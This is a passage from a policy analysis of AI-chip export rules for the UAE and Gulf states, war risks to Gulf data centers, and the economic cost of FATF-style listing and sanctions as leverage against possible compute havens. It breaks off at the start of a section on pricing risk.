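BIS replaced much of this licensing with a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026. American export rules sort countries into groups. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS removed the UAE from two groups of countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and added it to group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies.

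Countries in Country Group A:5 can usually buy AI chips without a license. BIS kept the license requirement for the UAE, except when the company or agency receiving the chips and every end user are on the approved list.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | No expiry date |
| Eight American companies and their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
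| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | Approval expires April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | No | BIS intends to review its applications favorably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No | May apply to join the list |

The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Unlike G42 and Core42, they and the government agencies can also import some other sensitive goods without a license.

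The rule's approval of government agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations, or to agencies' contractors and grantees. The rule contains no explanation for this, but a likely reason is that the Emirati state owns stakes in a great many businesses, and approving them as a group would let them import chips before U.S. officials had examined their customers or foreign partners. G42 is on the list because BIS approved it by name.

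Other companies can ask BIS for approval. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS says its decision will depend on American security interests and the applicant's record of compliance. An approved recipient still needs a license if a separate rule restricts the intended use or user.

### Must G42 become an American company?

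Two law firms give different dates for the end of G42's approval. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives April 10, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) gives April 6, 2027, which it describes as 270 days after the rule took effect.

April 6 is correct. The published rule gives that date twice, and it is 270 days after July 10. The April 10 date may come from counting 270 days from July 14, when the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

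If G42 and Core42 are not US companies by then, they will have to apply for approval like anyone else. The rule does not define "US company". Morrison Foerster takes it to mean a company headquartered in the United States, while Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

In the latest news, from September, Bloomberg reported that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to The Next Web, another option was to set up a new company in the United States. Century Financial's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* reports that G42 had also discussed raising billions of dollars from outside investors. These plans were still at an early stage, with about seven months left before the deadline.

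Selling most of G42 to Americans would reduce the host's revenue, because more than half of any profits the company paid out would go abroad. This may be the most expensive condition in the bargain, though the buyers would pay the current owners for their shares.

G42 could also buy as many chips as possible before April, since the rule has no provision for returning chips that have already arrived. But in late 2026, B300 orders were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. At that rate, an order placed on July 10 would arrive between early January and mid-April 2027, and any large order placed now would probably arrive too late.

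### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

In May 2025, Nvidia agreed to ship 18,000 GB300s to Humain, the company's first public order, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain*. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips that December, and some government services are reportedly using them. The 35,000 chips Washington approved in November 2025 are about 6 percent of the 600,000 in Humain's plans.

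The July rule did not change Saudi Arabia's status, so Humain still needs licenses. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for treatment similar to the UAE's and doubts that the United States can keep favoring the UAE. Humain is considering a share listing, though the plan was at an early stage in September.

American technology companies also announced deals with Qatari partners in 2025, but Qatar has gained less from them. The July rule left Qatar out too, and the war has given it more urgent problems than AI chips.

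### Did the United States give up its safeguards?

An article in Just Security makes the strongest case against the July rule. Before the rule, an export license could require G42 to keep Chinese customers off its chips, protect American companies' models from theft and report to the US government. The article argues that these requirements ended with the licenses, so Chinese companies could rent computing power in the UAE more easily and American officials would have less authority to find out. It also says the UAE made no new security commitments in return and no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia.

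The concern about Chinese renters is weaker now than in the summer, because the November rule on remote access also restricts large rentals from G42's data centers. Smaller rentals remain possible, and the rule does not replace any conditions on protecting models or reporting to the US government.

The article may also understate what the United States got, because the UAE had already agreed in 2025 to cut its AI ties with China. But that promise is hard to verify from outside, and Washington gave up a useful way to enforce it when it stopped requiring licenses.

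Other critics point to the Trump family's business interests. According to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, investors linked to the UAE put half a billion dollars into the family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, four days before President Trump's inauguration. The report lists at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE. MGX used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, has called for Lutnick to testify about the July rule. None of this proves that the investments caused the policy, and the Democrats have a political interest in suggesting that they did.

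Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the critics' commentary inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Parts of the rule support this view. Every end user has to be on the approved list, BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, and a G42 with an American headquarters or American owners would be easier for US authorities to supervise. The UAE has also tied itself more closely to the American military. In July the two countries set up a joint task force in Abu Dhabi to speed up the use of AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

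The rule seems to give the United States good control over who receives chips in the UAE but less control over what happens to the chips afterward. The expiry date gives Washington some leverage over G42 until April, but Emirati government agencies have no similar deadline.

### What the war did to the Gulf's advantage

In March 2026, soon after the war began, Iranian attacks damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again over the summer, after a ceasefire collapsed. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

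In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its purported location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

War also makes data centers more expensive. Just Security, two of whose contributors helped write the Carnegie paper on data-center economics, describes a fairly mild scenario in which construction takes six months longer, everything except the computing hardware costs 10 percent more to build, and war insurance costs 0.5 percent of the investment each year. The return on a data center in the UAE would then probably fall below the return on one in the United States.

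A rough check for a 1 GW site gives the same answer. It uses Carnegie's estimate of $5.4 billion for a one-year delay and Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion for the cost of the site, including $14 billion for things other than computing hardware. It counts twelve years of insurance payments, discounted at 6 percent a year.

| Effect of the war | Cost for a 1 GW site |
|---|---:|
| Six-month delay | $2.7 billion |
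| Higher construction costs | $1.4 billion |
| War insurance | $1.8 billion |
| Total | about $6 billion |

Before the war, the UAE's advantage over the United States was worth about $3.5 billion for a site of this size. Even this mild scenario more than cancels that advantage, and the delay alone removes most of it. Insurance would cost $220 million a year, slightly more than a host makes from selling power and land. The data center's owner would pay for the insurance but could ask for cheaper electricity to compensate.

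The UAE is revising the plan for the campus. The project will probably become a network of data centers around the country instead of a single site of 10 square miles, according to four of the six people who spoke to Reuters. Officials are considering air defenses, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. They may also put some facilities underground and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first phase should go ahead at its current site with some added protection. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to being final or what it would cost. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the details.

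Spreading out the campus could make a future AI agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would have more sites to visit, and satellite images would show less of any underground site, although such a site would still have to release its heat somewhere.

### The first 200 MW

Khazna, G42's data-center builder, is still commissioning the first two buildings. In May 2025 the target for completing them was the end of 2026. By December 2025 the head of the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala was promising completion in the third quarter of 2026 (The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025)). The project has missed the third-quarter target but could still come close to the original one, even though the site is in a war zone. Khazna is also about to deliver a separate 100 MW AI data center in Ajman, according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*.

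Epoch AI estimates that the two buildings will have the computing power of 253,000 H100s and cost $7.6 billion. By the Middle East Institute's ratio of chips to power, filling 200 MW would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, nearly three times the number G42 could buy under the November 2025 approval. However, American tenants could bring their own chips, and since July they have not needed licenses to do so.

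The remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE is unlikely to be finished before the middle of 2028. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, work on eight more buildings would have started in December 2025 and taken a year and a half, bringing the site to 1 GW by the third quarter of 2027. But Telecompaper reports that Khazna is only now mobilizing for the next phase. Even finishing by mid-2028 would require that phase to cover all eight buildings and construction to go as quickly as Epoch assumed.

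### Why the Gulf states accepted conditions

The UAE and Saudi Arabia accepted American security conditions because the best chips were available only on those terms. Both had electricity, money and working relationships with Chinese suppliers, so in some ways they were well placed to refuse. But G42 promised to give up Chinese hardware more than a year before the campus deal, and the UAE kept negotiating through two years of license delays when it could have turned to China. The UAE's wealth did not exempt it from the license requirement, although its investment pledges probably helped.

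The UAE also seems to have lost little rent by accepting the conditions. In April 2026, Chinese customers showed no sign of paying higher rents than Americans, so a data center with only American tenants could earn about as much as one with Chinese tenants. A ban on large training runs might change this, but the UAE has never had to turn down an offer from a developer trying to escape such a ban.

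It is also unclear how much of the UAE's reward was for its security record. The July rule cites the country's export controls, but it also praises its role in the war with Iran and its investments in the United States. Other governments might reasonably conclude that military help and money matter more than careful checks on customers. Few potential hosts could provide as much of either, so Paraguay or Turkmenistan would probably be offered much less and have less to lose by refusing.

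The Gulf deals suggest that offering access to chips can keep some of the most capable potential hosts from becoming havens for unregulated compute. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are two of the four countries that could probably power a 1 GW cluster now, and both want far more chips than they have. This leverage weakens as their data centers fill. The first two buildings at Stargate UAE could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than two weeks, and the July rule does not limit the size of a training run. If an agreement later set a cap near that level, enough chips to exceed it would already be in the UAE, although American companies would operate many of them.

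## What does it cost a country to be listed as non-cooperative?

Controls on chip sales give other governments little leverage over a state whose data centers are already full of chips. Those governments could still list the state, which means publicly naming it as non-cooperative, either through an international body or as a group. A listing can harm the country without any formal penalty, because foreign banks and investors treat it as a warning and do less business there.

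No list of compute havens exists, so the best evidence comes from the listing of countries with weak controls on money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created to set standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, keeps a grey list of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses in their controls. The most recent estimates suggest that joining this list reduces foreign capital inflows by 1.3–2.6 percent of GDP while the effect lasts. At the top of that range, a country with a GDP of $50 billion would receive $1.3 billion less foreign capital in a year. Its loss of income would be much smaller, perhaps $65–325 million a year on the assumptions below.

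### How a list without penalties causes losses

A bank in a small country usually has to send dollars abroad through accounts at larger foreign banks, known as correspondent banks. The law requires these banks to check for money laundering, and regulators can fine them heavily if they fail. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) reports that American fines of this kind peaked at $15 billion in 2014. More than half of that was a single penalty against the French bank BNP Paribas for violating sanctions on Iran.

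When FATF lists a country, banks that do business there tend to check more closely who owns each account and where the money came from. One British bank estimated that such checks could add £7,000–20,000 to the cost of a correspondent relationship that normally cost no more than £2,400 to maintain. A relationship that earned the bank £5,000 would be profitable at the old cost but lose money at the new one, even if every customer were honest.

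Software speeds up banks' reaction to a listing. Many banks keep country-risk ratings in automated systems and typically update them only when FATF publishes its list, in February, June and October (Lagarda and Verastegui, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, 2026). Payments that used to go through automatically may then need an employee's review. Exporters in the listed country get paid later, importers have more trouble getting credit, and some foreign lenders decide that doing business there isn't worth the effort.

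The damage from a listing should depend on how much foreign banks fear their own regulators. *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025) offers some support for this. It finds that money-laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement, even though the underlying risk is lower in the advanced economies.

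### Two estimates of the fall in capital inflows

Capital inflows are the money that foreigners put into a country by buying companies, shares and bonds or by making loans. The largest estimate of how grey-listing affects them comes from the International Monetary Fund. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) finds that inflows fall by 7.6 percent of GDP on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as loans each account for roughly a third of the drop. During the global financial crisis, about a quarter of emerging and developing economies had a larger quarterly decline.

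The paper uses quarterly data for 2000–2017 on 89 countries, most of them emerging or developing. Because of gaps in the data, the main estimate covers 81 countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. Capital flows also depend on many other things, including American interest rates, commodity prices and credit ratings, so Kida and Paetzold began with 2,842 possible control variables. They narrowed these down with lasso, a method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find what predicts capital inflows and once to find what predicts a listing, and controlled for every variable that either run selected. The estimate compares a country's inflows from three quarters before a listing to three quarters after it with its inflows in other quarters.

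Lagarda and Verastegui, writing for the Inter-American Development Bank, find a much smaller effect. They use data on capital flows from 2000 to 2024 for 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed, and records of payment messages between banks from 2010 to 2017.

The study's first design resembles the IMF paper's. With lasso, capital inflows fall by 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP around a listing and banking inflows by 2.1 percent. The estimates are 2.3 and 1.8 percent with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees and can detect relationships that lasso misses.

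The second design measures only the sudden change when FATF publishes its decision. It fits one trend line to the four quarters before publication and another to the quarters from publication onward, giving the most weight to the quarters closest to the date. The gap between the two lines is the estimated effect, which is 1.4 percent of quarterly GDP for capital inflows and 1.25 percent for banking inflows. These figures are lower than the first set partly because the second design does not count investors who see a listing coming and leave early.

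Estimates from the same method show that capital inflows rise by about 0.86 percent of quarterly GDP after a country gets off the list, and banking inflows by 0.76 percent. Each rise is 60 percent of the original drop, though the recovery ranges from 40 to 70 percent across different versions of the calculation. The banking estimate is uncertain because its margin of error includes no recovery. Lagarda and Verastegui think recovery is incomplete because banks that closed correspondent accounts have to pay to set them up again. Their method covers only about a year after delisting, so inflows may recover further after that.

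Capital inflows fall by 2.5 percent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies, compared with 1.2 percent in advanced economies, where the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effect differs less by openness. Inflows fall by 2.6 percent of GDP in countries that trade more than the median and by 2.1 percent in the rest, and the gap between countries with more and less open capital markets is similar.

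### What a percentage of quarterly GDP means

Both papers measure quarterly capital inflows as a share of that quarter's GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $50 billion, or $12.5 billion a quarter, a fall of 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP is $325 million and a fall of 7.6 percent is $950 million. If the 2.6 percent fall lasts one quarter, the country misses out on capital worth 0.65 percent of its annual GDP. If it lasts four quarters, the total is $1.3 billion, or 2.6 percent of annual GDP.

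Lagarda and Verastegui also publish annual figures, which look much smaller. In their first design, capital inflows fall by 0.5–0.6 percent of annual GDP. But this figure averages in the quarters when the countries were off the list, and weighted by GDP, those quarters make up about 77 percent of the total. It therefore doesn't measure what a full year on the list would cost.

### Why the two papers disagree

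One estimate is about three times the other, even though both use the same units. The mix of countries doesn't explain the gap, because Lagarda and Verastegui's figure for emerging and developing economies alone is still only 2.5 percent. The period measured around each listing explains part of the gap at most. When Kida and Paetzold narrowed theirs to one quarter on either side, the fall shrank to 4.8 percent, which is still nearly twice Lagarda and Verastegui's highest estimate.

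How the papers handle worldwide events may matter more. Lagarda and Verastegui compare countries within the same quarter, which removes the effect of anything that hit all of them at once. Kida and Paetzold compare them only within the same year and add controls for global conditions. More than twenty countries joined the grey list in February 2010, when the financial crisis was still disrupting the world economy, so Kida and Paetzold's IMF estimate could include some of that disruption. Neither paper tests this explanation.

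The lower range seems more reliable because it draws on more listed countries and a longer period, and different methods produce similar results. But the second design depends on few cases. When Lagarda and Verastegui excluded countries that FATF had listed more than once, they had 25 listings for capital inflows and 13 for banking inflows.

### Payments data and the studies that found little

Collin and colleagues studied payments instead of capital. They used monthly records from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international transfers, for more than 200 countries and territories between 2004 and mid-2014. Listed countries received 7–10 percent fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. The records count payments but don't give their value, so losing many small transfers would appear as a bigger drop than losing one large loan. The study found only weak signs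 of lower exports and no reliable effect on remittances or aid.

Payments seemed to take a year or more to respond to a listing, but Lagarda and Verastegui find that money coming in drops immediately. Perhaps lenders hold back new loans at once and banks close ordinary customers' accounts more slowly, but neither study shows this.

Several earlier studies, which Kida and Paetzold review, found much smaller effects. Kudrle found little systematic effect on banking in 38 tax havens. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no consistent effect on foreign banks' claims in 126 countries. Farías and Almeida found that direct investment in Latin America and the Caribbean fell by only 0.3–0.4 percent of GDP, based on seven listed countries. Morse, whose sample included ten listed countries, by contrast found a 15–16 percent drop in bank inflows.

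| Study | Period | What it measured | Effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 2000–2007 | Offshore banking | Little or none |
| Farías and Almeida | 2000–2006 | Direct investment | Down 0.3–0.4% of GDP |
| Balakina and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Foreign banks' claims | None consistent |
| Morse | 2010–2015 | Bank inflows | Down 15–16% |
| Collin and colleagues | 2004–2014 | Number of payments received | Down 7–10% |
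| Kida and Paetzold | 2000–2017 | Capital inflows | Down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 2000–2024 | Capital inflows | Down 1.4–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

The two studies whose data end by 2007 cover years when regulators rarely imposed large fines, so banks had less reason to react. The later null result is harder to dismiss, though annual data can hide a drop that lasts a few months. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite 2024 research in which the estimated effect depended on which countries were in the sample and how the researchers defined a listing. Banks have many other risk lists and detailed information about individual customers, so some may give FATF's list little weight.

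### Would the money have left anyway?

FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, and weak controls often go with corruption and unreliable courts, which deter investors with or without a listing. Comparing each country with its own past removes the effect of any weakness that stays constant, but not the effect of conditions that worsen just before the listing. A large banking scandal, for example, could both trigger a listing and scare away lenders.

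Lagarda and Verastegui's second design is the best answer to this problem so far. FATF meets on a fixed calendar and countries can't choose the quarter in which it lists them, so a sudden drop at publication is more likely to come from the listing than from a slow decline. They repeated the analysis 500 times with the listing dates moved at random to other FATF meetings. The false dates produced effects close to zero, and the real estimate was far outside their range. However, other bad news in the same quarter could also contribute to the drop.

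Listed countries also change their laws to get off the list. Lee, Fracassi and Roukny find in *No Country for Dirty Money?* that stronger rules following FATF evaluations reduce trade between pairs of countries by 4 percent and raise foreign direct investment by 8 percent. A country that reforms while on the list may therefore attract investment that hides part of the damage from being listed. A compute haven that refused to change its policy would not attract this investment.

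Some of the missing money may also arrive through informal transfer networks and digital currencies, which official statistics leave out. Kida and Paetzold looked at the unexplained items in countries' accounts, where hidden inflows would tend to appear, and found a slight increase, too small to explain most of the drop.

### From lost capital to lost income

If a foreign bank decides not to lend a country $100 million, the country has $100 million less to spend this year, but it also owes $100 million less. The lasting loss is what the country would have earned from the money after paying the lender:

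income lost per year = missing capital × (return on investment − share that goes to foreign investors)

Suppose all the missing capital would have gone into new factories, roads and equipment. Each dollar would have added 12 cents a year to output, and foreign lenders and owners would have taken 7 cents of that in interest and profits. The country's residents then lose 5 cents a year for each missing dollar.

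A sudden shortage of credit can do more harm than this at first, because firms put off projects and can't pay for supplies. The last column of the table assumes that each missing dollar reduces income by 25 cents in the first year. These rates are illustrative, since none of the grey-list studies measures income. The economy in the table has a GDP of $50 billion, and the fall in inflows lasts one year.

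| Fall in inflows, share of GDP | Missing capital | Lasting loss of income, per year | First-year loss with a credit squeeze |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.3% | $0.65 billion | $33 million | $160 million |
| 2.6% | $1.3 billion | $65 million | $325 million |
| 7.6% | $3.8 billion | $190 million | $950 million |

In the middle row, the country loses between 0.1 and 0.7 percent of its GDP, even though its capital inflows fall by 2.6 percent. The lasting loss could be larger if the missing investment would have trained workers or brought in new technology, or smaller if domestic savers filled the gap.

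The loss grows the longer a country stays on the list. At least seven of the fifteen potential hosts compared earlier have been listed: Kuwait, Qatar, Ethiopia, Paraguay, Turkmenistan, Brunei and Nauru. Lagarda and Verastegui record stays ranging from eight months, for Qatar, to more than five years, for Nauru. If inflows stayed 2.6 percent of GDP lower for three years, the missing capital would reach $3.9 billion and the lasting loss would be about $195 million a year, close to what a host earns from selling power and land to a 1 GW site. If 40–70 percent of the lost inflows returned after delisting, inflows would still be $0.4–0.8 billion a year below their old level.

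Some listed countries may also fare worse than the average. Kida and Paetzold warn that a sudden loss of inflows can drain a vulnerable country's foreign reserves and force it to seek an IMF loan. A government that started hosting AI compute because it was short of dollars would be especially exposed to this risk.

### Would an AI list have the same effect?

An AI list with no legal duties attached would probably do less damage to a country's economy as a whole than grey-listing does. Banks cut ties with grey-listed countries largely because the law makes them responsible for stopping money laundering, but no law yet requires them to find out what a borrower's chips are training. Unless governments created such a duty, a bank could ignore an AI listing without risking a fine.

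Governments could require banks to check loans to large data centers or payments for AI chips, but building a system like FATF's would take time. FATF was founded in 1989 and did not list any countries until 2000.

The risk of money laundering also spreads more widely through an economy than the risk of a forbidden training run. Almost any payment could involve laundered money, so a grey listing affects exporters and families receiving money from abroad. A forbidden training run involves one site and a few companies, so banks have no obvious reason to worry about the country's coffee exports. Lenders to data centers would worry, as they did in Malaysia, because a data center that can't get chips can't repay its loans. For a host with AI ambitions, losing chips and lawful AI investment could easily cost more than the general effect on capital inflows.

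The effect of an AI list would also depend on who published it. According to a Lawfare review of Morse's research, FATF has unusual expertise and legitimacy, whereas a similar list that the European Commission tried to introduce in 2019 failed. An AI list from a handful of rival governments might also fail, particularly if the listed countries could plausibly call it an attempt to protect American companies.

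The grey list may understate the cost to a compute haven in one respect, because countries on it have agreed to cooperate, while a haven would be openly refusing. A haven would be closer to the countries on FATF's blacklist, which have made too little progress or won't cooperate.

A listing would also hurt some potential hosts more than others. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can replace some foreign capital with their own large funds, although the UAE, as a financial center, has a lot of foreign business to lose. Ethiopia and Paraguay probably depend more on foreign lenders. These are inferences, since neither main study examines countries with large savings abroad.

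### When sanctions back the list

Banks can still legally do business with a grey-listed country, and a bank that finds this profitable can do extra checks and stay. Financial sanctions make some or all of that business illegal, whatever checks the bank does.

FATF has gone beyond warnings about Iran and North Korea and called on governments to take active countermeasures, which American regulators have turned into severe restrictions on access to the financial system. Collin and colleagues estimate that under these measures the two countries received about 40 percent fewer payments and sent about 30 percent fewer. By comparison, an ordinary grey listing reduced payments received by 7–10 percent and had no consistent effect on payments sent.

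The estimate covers only two countries, and both were under American, European or UN sanctions at around the same time, so it can't separate the effect of FATF's measures from that of the sanctions. It also adjusts for each country's long-run trend, which may hide part of the damage. Without that adjustment, the study's figures imply that payments received fell by almost 90 percent. Narrower sanctions have a much smaller effect. Across all countries under American, European or UN sanctions, the study found that payments sent fell by only 7–8 percent, mainly after 2008.

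If capital inflows fell in the same proportion as payments, countermeasures like those on Iran would do four to six times as much damage as a grey listing. For the $50 billion economy, the lost capital would rise from $1.3 billion to roughly $5–7 billion a year. This is a crude extrapolation, but it suggests that a government deciding whether to become a haven should worry more about whether sanctions would follow than about being named.

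Sanctions on an energy exporter also hurt its customers. With LNG still expensive, countries that import gas would be reluctant to cut off a supplier over a data center. Governments may therefore find it easier to threaten a small hydropower state with sanctions than to threaten a large gas exporter.

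## Who would build and run a cluster in a haven, and would customers trust it?

A haven could supply permission, land and perhaps power, but it would need foreign companies to finance, equip and run a large cluster. The home governments of most of those companies could forbid the work. Once the cluster was running, the host could raise its charges, seize the site or close it in return for a favor from other governments. If investors put that risk at 10 percent a year, a site with a four-year life would have to earn about 28 percent more, after running costs, than a safe one.

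### Which suppliers could their governments stop?

The United States already restricts what its citizens and companies may do abroad, even when no American goods are involved. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, a section of the export regulations, bars them from supporting certain foreign weapons programs and military intelligence services without a license. Support includes financing, transport, servicing and negotiation, and any contract or job the person knows may help those programs or services.

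The same section covers part of one commercial industry, chipmaking. Americans need a license to deliver or service foreign-made equipment for factories that produce advanced chips in China, or to authorize a delivery. Clerical staff are exempt, as are Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries.

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns Americans that they may need a license to help train a model for a Chinese company if they know the model is meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A ban on supporting forbidden training runs could copy this wording, but the US government would have to widen the rule to cover a commercial model that merely exceeded an agreement's cap.

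The table assumes that the supplier's home government has joined an AI agreement and is willing to pass such laws. The answers are inferences.

| Supplier | Could its home government forbid the work? | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | Yes, by banning finance for the site | A developer's own cash, or banks outside the agreement |
| Insurers | Yes, and public insurers could simply refuse | The owner bears the risk |
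| Builders | Yes, but many countries have capable firms | Builders from outside the agreement |
| Equipment makers | Yes | Very few for chips, more for turbines and transformers |
| Operator | Yes, even though the site is abroad | A local company, or one from outside the agreement |
| Maintenance staff | Yes, for its own citizens | Engineers of other nationalities |

Insurance could be harder to replace than the table suggests. Investors in risky countries often buy political risk insurance, which pays out if a government seizes their property, and some of the main sellers are public bodies. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) reports that Raymond Vernon, a Harvard scholar of multinational companies, worried that insurance from a World Bank agency and a US government agency was encouraging companies to enter Asian markets too quickly. Governments that supported an AI agreement would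 presumably tell such agencies not to insure investments in a haven.

The United States can also pressure non-American suppliers. BIS says it may add foreign companies to its Entity List for training models that could serve Chinese military intelligence, even if they broke no rule. Listing restricts a company's access to American goods. Washington's blacklisting of Megaspeed, the Singapore operator, in November was a warning to other suppliers. A company that needs American technology for its other customers would risk a lot by serving one haven.

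### American operators abroad

Many of the most experienced operators are American. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, using public information collected until the third quarter of 2024. The researchers searched 193 countries and found projects in 123. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

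The study also weights each project by its reported investment, a rough measure of computing capacity, because a simple tally would count a small government facility the same as a huge campus. Investment in the projects totaled $360 billion. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the investment, and for 56 percent of the investment in projects with a reported AI use. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5 percent of all investment, and only 1 percent was outside China.

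An American company running a cluster in a haven would have to obey both the host's laws and American law. A government can regulate what happens on its territory, and international law also lets it regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. Even if the host allowed a training run, the US government could demand records of what customers were running, order the company to cut them off, and punish it at home if it refused.

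Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control. A host could forbid the operator to hand over records, or take over the building to keep the chips running. The operator could still withdraw its staff and software support, so the host would need people who could run the cluster on their own.

The biggest gap in the study's data is the 36 percent of investment with no identified operator. American operators' share would be 48 percent if none of that investment were theirs and 84 percent if all of it were. Many projects also had no published investment figure, and a dollar buys more computing in some countries than in others. Chinese projects are probably undercounted. The researchers' standard search question covered "sovereign" computing projects and partnerships with large companies, which may have favored well-publicized American deals. The data also predate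 most of the building boom of 2025 and 2026.

Even if the 48 percent figure is accurate, the rest of the market is large enough for a haven to recruit from. Companies based in the host country operated 11 percent of the investment (not counting Chinese companies in China), so local operators exist. But 537 of the 775 projects involved a foreign government or company in some role, and every AI project with known chips used American designs. Russia had the highest rate of reported delays, cancellations and similar setbacks, at 36 percent of projects compared with 12 percent overall. Sanctions may explain some of that, though the study doesn't test it.

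### The bargain after construction

Vernon called the investor's problem the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a company invests, it can choose among several countries, so governments offer it good terms. Once it has built a mine or developed an oil field, it can't move the investment elsewhere, and the government can demand more.

A host could demand far more from a developer after a data center is built than before. Suppose a 1 GW site earns $12 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that such a site costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, so before building, a developer would agree to pay the host at most $3.5 billion a year. After construction, most of that cost is money the developer has already spent. If running the site costs $1 billion a year, the developer would do better to stay than to leave as long as the host demands less than $11 billion a year. The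 limit would be lower if the developer could ship the chips out and sell them, but the host controls the airport and could block the shipment.

The host could also seize the cluster and run it or sell the chips, or it could close the site in exchange for a diplomatic reward. Members of an AI agreement would badly want a forbidden cluster shut down, whereas other governments rarely gain much from the closure of a mine. A haven could collect fees for two years and then close the site in return for an end to sanctions. Malaysia acted against Megaspeed within days, and it had much less to gain than a haven would.

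Oil companies faced a similar problem when their governments protected them less. *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, a working draft by Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026), studies 7,450 oil and gas fields. In the late 1960s, military interventions by the United States, Britain and France fell from about 2.4 a year to one, and seizures of foreign property worldwide then rose from around 15 a year to 40. In countries with weak institutions, governments' share of oil profits rose by about 20 percentage points relative to countries with strong institutions.

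Companies from the three powers also developed their fields in weakly governed countries more slowly, taking two to four years longer to produce two thirds of a field's first 35 years of output. Companies from other countries, which had never had this protection, showed no clear change, so the 1973 oil price shock is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Paltseva and colleagues think the companies delayed deliberately, because a government that has been promised more money later has a reason not to seize the field now.

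This strategy would work badly for a cluster, because a delay of two to four years would use up most of the chips' useful life. A developer could instead install the chips in batches, so that the host always expected another one. But a haven that exporters had cut off would receive no more batches, so it would have less reason to keep the bargain as soon as the last shipment arrived.

### What would a host gain by seizing the chips?

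The oil fields in the study produced for about 33 years on average, while the owner of an AI data center might replace its chips after four years. At Epoch AI's depreciation rate of 24 percent a year, a host that seized a cluster with $30 billion of new hardware would get about $17 billion worth if it waited two years and $10 billion worth if it waited four.

A seized cluster would also need spare parts. As an illustration, if 5 percent of the chips failed each year and the host could not replace them, 81 percent would still work after four years; at 10 percent a year, 66 percent would. Failures in networking or cooling equipment could disable working chips too. The host would also need skilled staff. Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, found that governments were more likely to seize oil assets if they knew how to produce oil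 themselves. Few havens would have comparable experience with large clusters.

Other evidence makes seizure look more attractive to a host. Stroebel and van Benthem found that seizures were also more likely when oil prices were high and when the government had little to lose by breaking its word. In 2006, for example, Russia made Shell cut its share of the Sakhalin field from 55 to 27.5 percent, in a $7.5 billion deal that observers considered far below market value. Chip rents are high now, and a country already under sanctions would have less lawful investment to lose. A host that couldn't run the chips could still sell them abroad. Even six-year-old A100s have been gaining value in China, so seized chips may sell for more than the ordinary depreciation rate suggests.

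Short chip lives and a lack of parts probably make it unattractive for a haven to seize a cluster and run it for years. They protect the cluster's owner much less against higher charges or a quick sale of the chips, and not at all against other governments paying the haven to shut the cluster down.

### What the risk does to the price

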